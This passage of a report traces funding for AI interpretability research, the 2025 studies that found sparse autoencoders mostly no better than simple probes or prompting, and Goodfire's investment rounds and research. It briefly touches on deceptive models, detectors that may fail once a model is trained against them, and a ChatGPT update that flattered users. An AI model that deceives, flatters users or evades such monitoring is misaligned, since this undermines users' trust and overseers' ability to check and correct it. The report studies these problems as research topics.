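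A second Schmidt Sciences call, on the science of trustworthy AI, closed nine days earlier. It offered grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to more than $5 million in the other, a higher maximum than in the call reserved for interpretability. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger grants. The call's aims were to explain why trained models end up with the wrong goals, to develop better tests and interventions, and to oversee systems that outperform people. An interpretability project could fit the second aim, which included controlling what models learn as well as what they say.

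### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the programme would fund research into alignment, control and interpretability, and that it launched a week after the White House called for similar funding. The government also justified the programme on economic grounds, saying that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to using AI.

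Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures, another of Transluce's donors, were among the first partners. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined later, bringing the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Startups could apply as well as universities and nonprofits, and private funders might invest in commercial projects, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, so the programme overlapped with venture capital, unlike most grants.

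AISI's interpretability agenda contains the clearest link between Anthropic's papers and a public call for research. AISI wrote that some expensive new methods "may substantially advance our insight into neural network internals", citing *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* as examples. But it wanted a way to get similar value from sparse autoencoders at a fraction of the cost, and it worried that autoencoders may learn detectors with "holes" in them.

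The sparsity penalty can produce such a hole. Suppose a model represents "city" as the direction (1, 0) and what is specific to Paris as (0, 1), so that text about Paris gives the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with those two directions needs both features at strength 1, for a total of 2. If it instead has a Paris feature along (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the activation from that feature alone at strength 1.41, which lowers the penalty. An autoencoder that learns its encoder separately from its decoder, as Anthropic's did, can therefore learn to keep the "city" feature inactive on text about Paris. Someone who tests the feature on London, Tokyo and Lagos will find that it works. The mistake could be serious if the feature stood for weapons and missed one particular weapon.

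AISI also doubted that the methods would carry over to future models. Researchers name features by reading the words that activate them, which may not work if a model does most of its reasoning without producing words, or if a superhuman system uses concepts that people don't have. AISI also wrote that no method for steering a model by changing its internal representations had yet proved reliable. It nevertheless made lie detection its first topic, and applicants could study whether a detector stops working after developers train a model against it, or whether it confuses an intention to deceive with uncertainty.

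In the forum version of the agenda, The Alignment Project said that UK AISI had deliberately focused on areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". Interpretability is an odd fit for that description, since it was already one of the community's most popular subjects. UK AISI explained elsewhere that its most detailed questions were about scalable oversight (using AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems) and that it wanted to bring other areas up to the same level. It probably included interpretability more to complete the list than because it thought the subject was neglected.

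More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about one in 14 succeeded, with an average of around £450,000. It described three of the winning projects in its announcement, and none of them uses dictionary learning:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system from two parts that communicate in ordinary language, so that people can follow its reasoning.
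- Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training procedure with more predictable results.

Ganguli had received money for interpretability under Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, and now had a grant for a different approach to a similar problem. Three examples out of 60 are too few to tell whether other winners work on interpretability.

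In March 2026, AISI expected to reopen applications that summer, according to *Our priority research areas*. By August, it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Counting the awards

The table includes awards to one named recipient whose stated purpose was wholly or largely interpretability, if the funder published the sum and the year. This excludes grants within mixed programmes, such as the Oxford award. The table also omits awards that appear only as separate entries in the grant databases of Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the true totals are higher.

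| Period | Awards | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Northeastern (Open Philanthropy) | $0.6 million |
| January to September 2023 | Leap Labs (Long-Term Future Fund), Apollo Research and Northeastern (Open Philanthropy) | $1.8 million |
| 2024 | Northeastern (NSF), Northeastern (Open Philanthropy) | $10.1 million |

By this rule, awards totaled $2.4 million before October 2023 and $10.1 million after it. Open Philanthropy's updated list for the 2021 call names five interpretability recipients. At the ceiling of $1 million each, they would add $5 million to the earlier sum, or $7 million with the two people named only in the other version of the list. Either addition would make the increase much smaller. NSF's grant accounts for 89% of the later sum, and both 2024 awards went to Bau's university. The figures show that public money arrived and went to a researcher whom donors already trusted,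 but not that many new interpretability groups received grants after Anthropic's results.

The bigger sums of 2025 and 2026 came through mixed programmes that did not break down their announced totals by topic, so interpretability's share of safety funding cannot be calculated without sorting the individual awards. As a rough guide to the scale, if Open Philanthropy had spread its $40 million evenly over the 21 areas on its list, the seven on transparency would have received about $13 million. That is more than all the interpretability grants from before October 2023, even with the generous estimate for the 2021 call. The spread was probably uneven, since only one of the eight areas Open Philanthropy starred as favourites was in the transparency group.

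Some funders also backed several programmes, so there were fewer separate decisions to fund this research than there were programmes. Eric Schmidt's money went into OpenAI's fast grants, the AI Safety Fund, the Alignment Project, Transluce and the Schmidt Sciences calls. Anthropic helped pay for the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, and the Alignment Project's agenda cited Anthropic's papers as a reason for more research.

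## Negative results and Goodfire's $50 million round, 2025

Between January and March 2025, three studies tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) outperformed simpler methods on practical tasks, and found that they mostly did not. On 17 April, Goodfire, whose product Ember ran on SAEs, announced a $50 million round, about seven times its seed round. The studies had given anyone investing because of the dictionary-learning results good reason to hesitate, so the timing is a fairly clean test of what motivated the investors.

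### AxBench, January 2025

Steering had made Anthropic's work famous, and Goodfire sold steering through Ember. In January, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with ordinary ways of controlling a model. Most of the team worked at Stanford University, and Open Philanthropy funded part of the research.

The researchers used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and the Gemma Scope autoencoders Google DeepMind had released for them. For each of the four layers they tested, they took 500 concepts from the public labels for Gemma Scope's features. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote text containing each concept, and the Gemma model supplied text without it. The rival methods learned from 144 of these examples per concept.

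The simplest rival, difference in means, needs only two averages:

w = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), w is (3, 0), which the researchers scaled to a length of one, giving (1, 0). To detect the concept in new text, they measured how far its activations pointed along w. To steer, they added a multiple of w to the activation:

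x̃ = x + αw

They steered with autoencoder features in the same way, using the feature's direction in place of w.

In the steering test, each method had to work a concept into the model's answers to ordinary requests. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), for following the request (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

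An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5. A zero in any category makes the whole score zero, as when a chatbot brings up the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the question. For detection, the team reported the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a text with the concept than to a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
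|---|---|---|
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

To steer by prompting, the researchers had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put that instruction before the request. This free technique beat the autoencoders in 94.5% of comparisons, with ties counted as half a win, and was the obvious alternative for a company thinking of buying Ember.

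The detection scores are weaker evidence against dictionary learning than they appear. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a suitable feature but the automatic labels had identified the wrong one. They acknowledged that the labels tend to describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. The test was also easy, since counting words scored 0.914, perhaps partly because one model wrote the text with the concept and another wrote much of the text without it.

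Better labels might also make autoencoders more useful for steering. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) reported that autoencoders came close to LoRA on AxBench, an improvement on the earlier 0.165, when people used examples of the desired concept to select and label features. But LoRA had scored well below prompting, and this supervision gives up the main advantage of a sparse autoencoder, which is that nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. A company that wants a politer chatbot can name the concept it wants, but an auditor looking for a problem nobody has thought of cannot, and AxBench did not test that task.

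### Sparse probing, February 2025

On 23 February, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined detection on a larger scale. Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT, and the senior author was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The team reasoned that a detector built from a few meaningful features should have fewer ways to go wrong than one built from raw activations, especially when the training examples were few or faulty.

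They collected 113 sets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had run on the front page, whether a sentence was grammatical or whether an athlete played basketball. For each set they found the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear probe on those features alone. The competition was five standard methods that worked directly on the activations:

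- an ordinary linear probe
- the same kind of probe on a few statistical components of the activations
- copying the answer of the most similar examples
- a collection of decision trees
- a small neural network

They then tested whether adding the autoencoder would help someone who already had these five methods. For each dataset, an imaginary user picks the method that scores best on one set of examples, and the researchers score that choice on another set. Suppose the linear probe scores 0.90 on both sets, and the autoencoder probe scores 0.91 on the first and 0.88 on the second. The user picks the autoencoder and scores 0.88 instead of 0.90. With plenty of balanced data, the user picked the autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding it lowered the average score slightly.

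Kantamneni and colleagues then tested harder conditions, in which they had expected the autoencoders to have an advantage. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and flipped up to half of the labels. On average, the autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. The ordinary probe also generally performed better when the kind of text changed between training and testing. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, but scored 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it did not activate at all on French mentions of a living room.

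This result matters for safety monitoring, where the important text is often unlike the text used to build the detector. Some Anthropic features had responded to a concept in several languages, so not all features fail this way, but a user could not tell from the label "mentions of living rooms" that this one worked only in English.

Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes in October 2024, on a single dataset. Their probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni's used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the share on which autoencoder probes did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary probes use the whole text, by learning which tokens to attend to. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post on LessWrong,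 they wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong competing method.

Autoencoder features did help find faults in two datasets. One feature was active on ungrammatical sentences and often disagreed with the official answers in a well-known grammar dataset. The researchers had three large language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the vote contradicted the official answer for 25% of them. On those sentences, the single feature was right more often than the ordinary probe. Another feature revealed that the AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a detector could often tell them apart by the last character. The team later found that an ordinary probe could have exposed both faults. The autoencoder's remaining advantages were convenience, since public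 websites already had labels for its features, and the ability to split a detector into several named parts.

Kantamneni and colleagues published the paper at a leading machine-learning conference that year. They called it one carefully evaluated data point, not a verdict on the whole approach. They had tested eight autoencoder designs from October 2023 to December 2024 and found a slight upward trend that was not statistically significant. The trend gave a patient investor only weak support for backing a company that based its product's value on precise control.

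### Google DeepMind changes course, March 2025

In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, posted its own results. Its members wrote that they and much of the field had put a lot of energy into sparse autoencoders, so they had little reason to want a bad result. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose a task that AI companies care about, detecting when a user intends harm.

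The researchers trained detectors on harmful and harmless requests to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for a word count. The final test used 3,850 examples, with requests from different sources, jailbreaks the detectors had never seen, and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters.

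An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Detectors that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues found part of the cause by training a linear probe on the autoencoder's copies of the activations. The score dropped by at most 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had discarded information that the probe needed to generalise. Anthropic had reported in 2024 that such copies were imperfect, and this result showed a practical consequence.

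Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the fault was fixable. The model might have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not contain one, or the autoencoder might have learned the concept badly. They suspected a mixture of the two, and were no longer sure that even an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe at detecting harmful intent.

They lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders anyway. They wrote that their own result would not have been enough to justify this, but that AxBench, the sparse-probing study and a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model had given similar results. They speculated that the field had over-invested in the method and thought it might never be a "gamechanger". They planned to turn to comparing versions of a model, studying models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive,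 and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

Smith and colleagues kept autoencoders for exploration. Early on, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. After the team fixed this, the linear probe improved too, or at least stopped relying on question marks. They also thought autoencoders could help explain mysterious failures, when researchers do not know what to look for.

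These three studies are not independent of one another. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the sparse-probing paper and the DeepMind post, and all three studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope. None of them tested Goodfire's autoencoders. Still, Gemma Scope was among the best public collections of autoencoders, and the failures covered steering, detection and a realistic safety task. DeepMind's team responded as an evidence-led funder would, moving its staff's time to other methods while continuing to work on interpretability.

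### The Series A of 17 April

Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* names Menlo Ventures as the lead investor, joined by Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing, South Park Commons and others. Four of the seven named investors, including Menlo, had also invested in the seed round, so they stood to gain from a higher share price. Goodfire planned to spend the money on research and on developing Ember with customers. Neither Goodfire nor Menlo published a valuation.

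Anthropic reportedly contributed $1 million, only 2% of the round, but it brought Goodfire a large share of its publicity because this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. The headline of PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’* mentions Anthropic but not Menlo. Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI* names Anthropic first in its opening words, "Anthropic, Menlo Ventures, and other AI industry players". According to PYMNTS, Anthropic had raised $3.5 billion a month earlier and had promised to spend part of it on its own mechanistic interpretability research.

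Menlo may have committed to the round some weeks earlier, before DeepMind's post, so it is not certain what the investors knew. But by 17 April AxBench had been public for more than ten weeks and the sparse-probing paper for more than seven. Neither Menlo nor Goodfire mentioned any of the three studies when they announced the round.

### Menlo's reasons

Deedy Das, the partner who led the investment, explained it in an essay for Menlo Ventures. Goodfire was the first company from the Anthology Fund, Menlo's joint programme with Anthropic, to reach a full Series A, and Das's seat on its board was his first.

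Das wrote that Ember gave "direct, programmable access" to a model's internal thoughts and let users precisely shape its behaviour. Goodfire's press release has nearly the same sentences, so this is the company's description of itself rather than Menlo's assessment. Das gave no measurements and no comparison with prompting. Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, was more careful that same week, telling Fast Company that the technique "remains crude and at a high level and not precise". His description fits AxBench much better than Das's. By February 2026, Goodfire had deprecated its demonstration interface and API for sparse autoencoders.

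Das's evidence from science was better. Patrick Hsu, a co-founder of the Arc Institute, said that Goodfire's tools had helped his team extract new biological concepts from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Hsu was a collaborator and his statement was part of the publicity, but he was describing how his team had used the tools on a real problem. None of the three negative studies covered scientific models, which researchers interpret to learn things that nobody could have written into a prompt or a labelled dataset.

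Das was most specific about people. He cited Ho's previous company, which had passed $10 million in annual recurring revenue, and Tom McGrath's role in starting DeepMind's interpretability team. He also cited Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's team with Chris Olah, and Lee Sharkey, who "pioneered the use of sparse autoencoders in language models". The essay doesn't mention sparse autoencoders anywhere else, although Goodfire sold access to their features.

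These researchers' record is some reason to invest. Sharkey had helped develop dictionary learning before Anthropic published on it, and someone who did that may well find the next method too. But, like Lightspeed's reliance on the founders in 2024, this reason does not depend on any result about sparse autoencoders.

Das compared an unexplained AI model to an autopilot that nobody understands, and told Fast Company that black boxes were not feasible for sensitive work in law and finance. The negative studies do not refute this argument about the market either, because they did not measure how well a model's decisions could be explained. They do make it less likely that Goodfire's existing product could meet the need for explanations, because an explanation built from features that miss cases such as French living rooms could mislead a bank's customer. Goodfire already earned some revenue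 by sending teams to help client organisations with their models, and Ho reported requests from Fortune 500 companies, but neither he nor Das gave figures.

Das's last reason was Anthropic's participation, which he called "a show of conviction." He quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who described mechanistic interpretability as "among the best bets" for making AI understandable and steerable. Amodei endorsed the field but gave no opinion on Ember. Anthropic also knew the method's limits, since its own researchers had written the study of bias that Open Philanthropy cited in its 2025 call. Anthropic's investment therefore looks like a small bet on more interpretability research by capable people. Menlo, a large shareholder in Anthropic, presented it as support for a much larger bet on Goodfire.

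### The claim about DeepSeek R1

Das wrote in his essay that Goodfire was the only lab able to interpret DeepSeek R1, a claim that can be checked against other research. R1, a Chinese model, drew worldwide attention in early 2025 because it worked through problems at length before answering and anyone could download it.

Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reported that the company had trained the first sparse autoencoders on the full R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire released the autoencoders and described them as the first public ones for any model of that size, or for "a true reasoning model". Training them was a considerable engineering achievement, since most independent researchers would find it hard to run R1 at all.

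Das's version is wrong in two ways. First, other people had already interpreted a model from the R1 series. On 24 March 2025, a team mostly at Russian institutes published autoencoder features for an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 built on Meta's Llama (Galichin, Dontsov et al., *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*). They searched for features that were active on words like those people use when reconsidering, and picked out 30 by hand. Turning up one of these features made the model reason for longer and raised its score on a 30-problem mathematics contest from 46.6% to 53.3%, a gain of two problems. It also helped slightly on two larger tests, while some of the other features helped on one test and hurt on another. The evidence is modest, but this was the same kind of work on a smaller relative of the same model.

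"Interpret" is also a strong word for what Goodfire had done with the full model. It had found features for behaviour such as backtracking, where the model drops one line of reasoning and tries another. Steering failed until the model had written its usual opening, "Okay, so the user has asked a question about", and when researchers pushed some features too far, the model went back to its original behaviour. Goodfire guessed that R1 might notice its own confusion and correct course, and warned that suppressing dishonest answers in such models could need more sophisticated techniques. It had not yet investigated either effect systematically. It also said that sparse autoencoders had known limitations and did not solve the problem of interpretability.

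### Dario Amodei's essay

Within a week of the round, Amodei published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a long essay arguing for the field. The blogger Reece (2025) recommended it on 24 April. Amodei wrote that researchers were "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way", and said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Such a scan would probably reveal most kinds of fault in an advanced model, including a tendency to deceive.

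He feared this would be too late, because AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That goal is consistent with the later date for the full scan only if it means something well short of that scan.

Amodei wanted the scan mainly because a model's behaviour is weak evidence about whether it is deceptive. He wrote that asking a model whether it is deceptive is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. A scan of the model's internals could act as an independent check. He warned developers against training a model to pass the scan, because the check would then no longer be independent. He also expected interpretability to help block jailbreaks and to allow models to be used where the law requires an explanation, as in mortgage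 decisions.

Amodei's optimism rested mostly on two newer results. The first was work on circuits, which link features into steps. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. In the second, one Anthropic team hid a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The spring's negative studies had compared results with and without such tools in their own settings, but Amodei did not compare these teams with teams that lacked them.

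He did not mention those studies, but he accepted that there was still a gap between theory and practical value, and that Anthropic had probably found only a small fraction of the features in its models. The circuits are a reasonable answer to the critics if they reveal things that probes cannot. But they consist of features, and DeepMind's team had also been pessimistic about methods derived from sparse autoencoders.

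Anthropic stood to gain from the essay's recommendations, and Amodei was open about much of this. He wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability for a "unique" commercial advantage, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. He mentioned that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups but did not name Goodfire, and he thanked McGrath for comments on a draft without identifying him as a Goodfire founder. He also argued for export controls on chips to China, saying that a lead of one or two years would give democratic countries time to finish developing interpretability tools. Such controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, though Amodei had long supported them for other reasons.

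The essay came too late to persuade anyone to join the Series A, but it gave later investors a forecast, with a date attached, from the head of a leading AI company.

### Goodfire's case in July

In July 2025 Ho set out his own reasons in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. He began with an update to ChatGPT that April, which had made it flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's testers had felt that something was off, but its tests had not shown what. Ho wanted tools that could trace such a fault to its cause and fix it, and gave four reasons to think they were possible:

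- Models contain structure that people can understand. Goodfire had recovered a species' place on the tree of life from Evo 2's activations, and other researchers had found that language models store numbers along a helix and add them by rotating it.
- Scientists have learned to understand other complicated systems, such as living things, with far worse access. In a neural network, researchers can measure everything and repeat any experiment.
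- Interpretability can work without people naming the concepts first, so it can improve with more computing, as the rest of machine learning has done.
- The field is young. Ho guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on it full time.

These are decent arguments that interpretability as a whole will eventually succeed. The negative studies, however, tested whether a particular method was already more useful than simpler alternatives. Ho cited sparse autoencoders as proof that models contain understandable concepts, which none of the critics had denied. He did not claim that the autoencoders beat prompting or linear probes, and his 11 references do not include AxBench, the sparse-probing paper or the DeepMind post.

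Ho almost certainly knew of the negative results. He did cite Subhash Kantamneni's paper on how models add numbers, and Kantamneni was also the lead author of the sparse-probing study. The paper on addition is an example of successful interpretability that used methods other than sparse autoencoders. Ho also cited a survey led by Sharkey, which DeepMind's team had recommended for a fuller list of the flaws in sparse autoencoders. He thanked Sharkey and Olah for comments on a draft.

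Ho's piece also shows that Goodfire was pursuing more than one approach. He said he was hopeful about several techniques, including a newer one that breaks down a model's parameters instead of its activations, but acknowledged that "success is not guaranteed". He listed comparing versions of a model among the most useful applications, a topic DeepMind's team had also chosen when it turned away from sparse autoencoders.

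His third reason comes closest to answering the three studies. They all tested tasks in which people knew beforehand what to look for, and a prompt or a probe is hard to beat at such tasks. A dictionary of features should have an advantage in finding faults that nobody has identified yet. The flattering version of ChatGPT would have been a good test of this, but Ho did not report one. He wrote that with good debugging tools OpenAI "might" have traced its testers' unease to a cause before the release.

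## Goodfire's research, products and $150 million round, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 Goodfire published work on DNA, Alzheimer's disease and false statements by chatbots. It raised $150 million in February 2026, three times what it had raised in April 2025. Its researchers kept using dictionary learning for some purposes despite the negative results, but the best-documented result of the period uses probes.

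| Work | Year | Method | Relation to dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the DNA model Evo 2 | 2025 | Sparse autoencoder | Rests on it |
| Paint with Ember, an image editor | 2025 | Sparse autoencoder | Rests on it |
| Parameter decomposition | 2025 | Splits up the network's parameters | Replaces it |
| Alzheimer's biomarker | 2026 | Finds what a diagnostic model relies on | Goodfire credited no dictionary when it announced its funding |
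| Fewer hallucinations | 2026 | Probes | Does without it |
| Geometry of representations | 2026 | Describes curved shapes in the activations | Tries to correct it |

### Features in a DNA model

Evo 2, the nonprofit Arc Institute's DNA model, learned from genomes in all domains of life and predicts DNA letter by letter, much as a language model predicts words. According to Contrary Research, Goodfire trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Evo 2's layer 26. OpenAI's autoencoders had kept the k strongest features for every token, but Goodfire's type, BatchTopK, keeps the strongest across a whole batch of positions, so k is only an average. With a budget of six features for three positions, a position in a complicated stretch of DNA can use four and one in a repetitive stretch none.

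Nobody had told the autoencoder any biology, but some of its features matched known elements of the genome. They included the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell uses to make a protein and the parts it cuts out, and prophages, which are viral DNA that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome. Goodfire scored the matches with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of a feature's activations that fall on the right element, and R is the share of the element that the feature covers. If a feature is active at 100 positions, 80 of them inside prophages, and the genome has 160 prophage positions, then P is 0.8, R is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62. In 2024, Anthropic had not managed to measure R for Claude's features. R is easier to measure in genomes because biologists have already marked where many elements begin and end.

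Most of the features Goodfire displayed scored high, according to Contrary Research. But Goodfire had chosen them because they corresponded to known concepts, so the scores show that the dictionary can recover biology people already understand. Researchers have no labels to compare with a feature for something unknown, so they would have to test it in the laboratory.

The Arc partnership became public in February 2025, before the $50 million round, so Goodfire probably paid for much of this work with its seed money. In May 2025 Goodfire applied the same type of autoencoder to an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL-Turbo. Its Paint with Ember tool divided the image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches and let users place any of 10,240 features on a patch, such as the one for a Bitcoin logo.

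### Splitting up the parameters

At Goodfire, Lee Sharkey, an early developer of sparse autoencoders, worked on an alternative to them that breaks down a network's parameters instead of its activations. *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) describes the 2025 version, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), as removing components one by one to see whether the output changes, which slightly simplifies the actual procedure.

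A layer multiplies its input by a table of parameters, W. SPD writes this table as a sum of very simple ones:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the input, v, and writes to one direction in the output, u. For every input, a small extra network estimates how important each piece is, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

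where r is a random number between 0 and 1, and requires the output to stay the same. A piece with g = 1 stays whole, and a piece with g = 0 can shrink by any amount. A penalty keeps the total importance low, so that the method explains each output with few pieces.

The random shrinking detects pieces that cancel each other out, which simple removal would miss. Suppose two supposedly unimportant pieces add +5 and −5 to the output. Removing both changes nothing. But multiplying them by random numbers such as 0.3 and 0.8 makes them add 1.5 and −4, so the output changes by −2.5 and training has to find a better split.

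This approach addresses one of the main complaints about dictionaries. The features of Claude 3 Sonnet left up to about a third of the variance in the activations unexplained, whereas the pieces in SPD have to add up to the network's own parameters. These pieces also describe what the network does to its input, which a list of active concepts does not. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a February 2026 Goodfire essay, the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, still listed parameter decomposition among the tools that needed more work and wrote that the field was only beginning to succeed at understanding circuits.

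### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Prima Mente, a healthcare startup and one of Goodfire's first customers, built a model that looks for signs of Alzheimer's disease in cell-free DNA, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. SiliconANGLE reported that Goodfire analysed the model and found that it relied mainly on the length of the fragments. The finding came out on 28 January 2026, eight days before the funding announcement.

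If the result holds up, it is a good example of what interpretability could do for science. Laboratories can measure fragment length without an AI model, so researchers could test the idea directly or build a simpler diagnostic test on it. Goodfire called it "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large general-purpose model). SiliconANGLE wrote that the scientific literature had no data on the diagnostic significance of fragment length. This can only be true of Alzheimer's disease, since cancer researchers had used fragment length for years.

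The analysis is direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about the disease. A model can rely on fragment length because the disease changes it, or because the patients in the training data differed from the healthy people in some other way, such as age or how clinics stored their blood. Only tests on new groups of patients can distinguish between these explanations. Goodfire says it helps its scientific partners reduce such confounders.

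### Using probes to reduce hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, works well for mathematics and code because a program can check the answers cheaply. Checking whether a biographical claim is a hallucination takes a person or a second AI model with web search, which costs too much to do millions of times. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire took the reward from the model's own activations.

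They used Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, searched the web and labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as true or false. The researchers trained four probes on Gemma's activations to imitate these labels, and used them as follows:

1. The first probe marks the words that make a checkable claim.
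2. The second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If that probability is high enough, Gemma sees the claim again in a separate context. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage doing so.
4. A third probe grades retractions and a fourth grades corrections.

The reward was the probe's grade multiplied by two scores from the original Gemma model, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so the researchers also pushed the model towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

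After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Out of every 100 original hallucinations, about 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer mistakes to begin with. Another 35 disappeared because the corrections stayed in the text while the model wrote the rest of its answer, which kept it from building on its errors and seemed to make it more careful. Repairing individual claims removed a net 13.

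Training and monitoring together halved hallucinations, but most of that gain requires the monitoring system to stay on. The original model, with the same probes and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning, cut hallucinations by about 31%. The trained model without the probes running cut them by 10%.

About 85% of the claims the monitor flagged in the trained model's answers were hallucinations, but it caught only 56% of all the hallucinations in those answers. Of the hallucinations the monitor caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the other 42% badly.

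Side effects were small. Nine of ten standard benchmark scores changed by about one point at most, and the tenth, a test of general knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it did not avoid mistakes by saying less. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1.

Prasad and colleagues estimated that Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064 for the first 300 steps of rewards, while the probes cost about $3,818. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account for the public, put the whole training run at roughly $2,500. The two lower figures don't agree, but each is only about 1% of the Gemini estimate.

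In a comparison without any training, Goodfire had the original Gemma write 256 possible replies for each suspected hallucination. Picking the best reply with the probes gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than asking Gemma to score its own replies from 1 to 10. Prompting had until then been the strongest rival to Goodfire's methods. The activations contained information about the truth that the model did not use when asked directly.

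Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final answers. If it is systematically wrong about some kinds of claims, the probes learned its mistakes and the evaluation counted them as successes. The study also covered only one model and one behaviour.

### The geometry of representations

Open Philanthropy had pointed out in 2025 that a model might store the days of the week as points on a circle. Goodfire's researchers made such shapes a main topic. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, McGrath and his co-founder Dan Balsam explained their shift from sparse autoencoders to the geometry of a model's internal representations. In a later episode, *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam spoke of "concept manifolds", using the mathematical term for smooth curved shapes.

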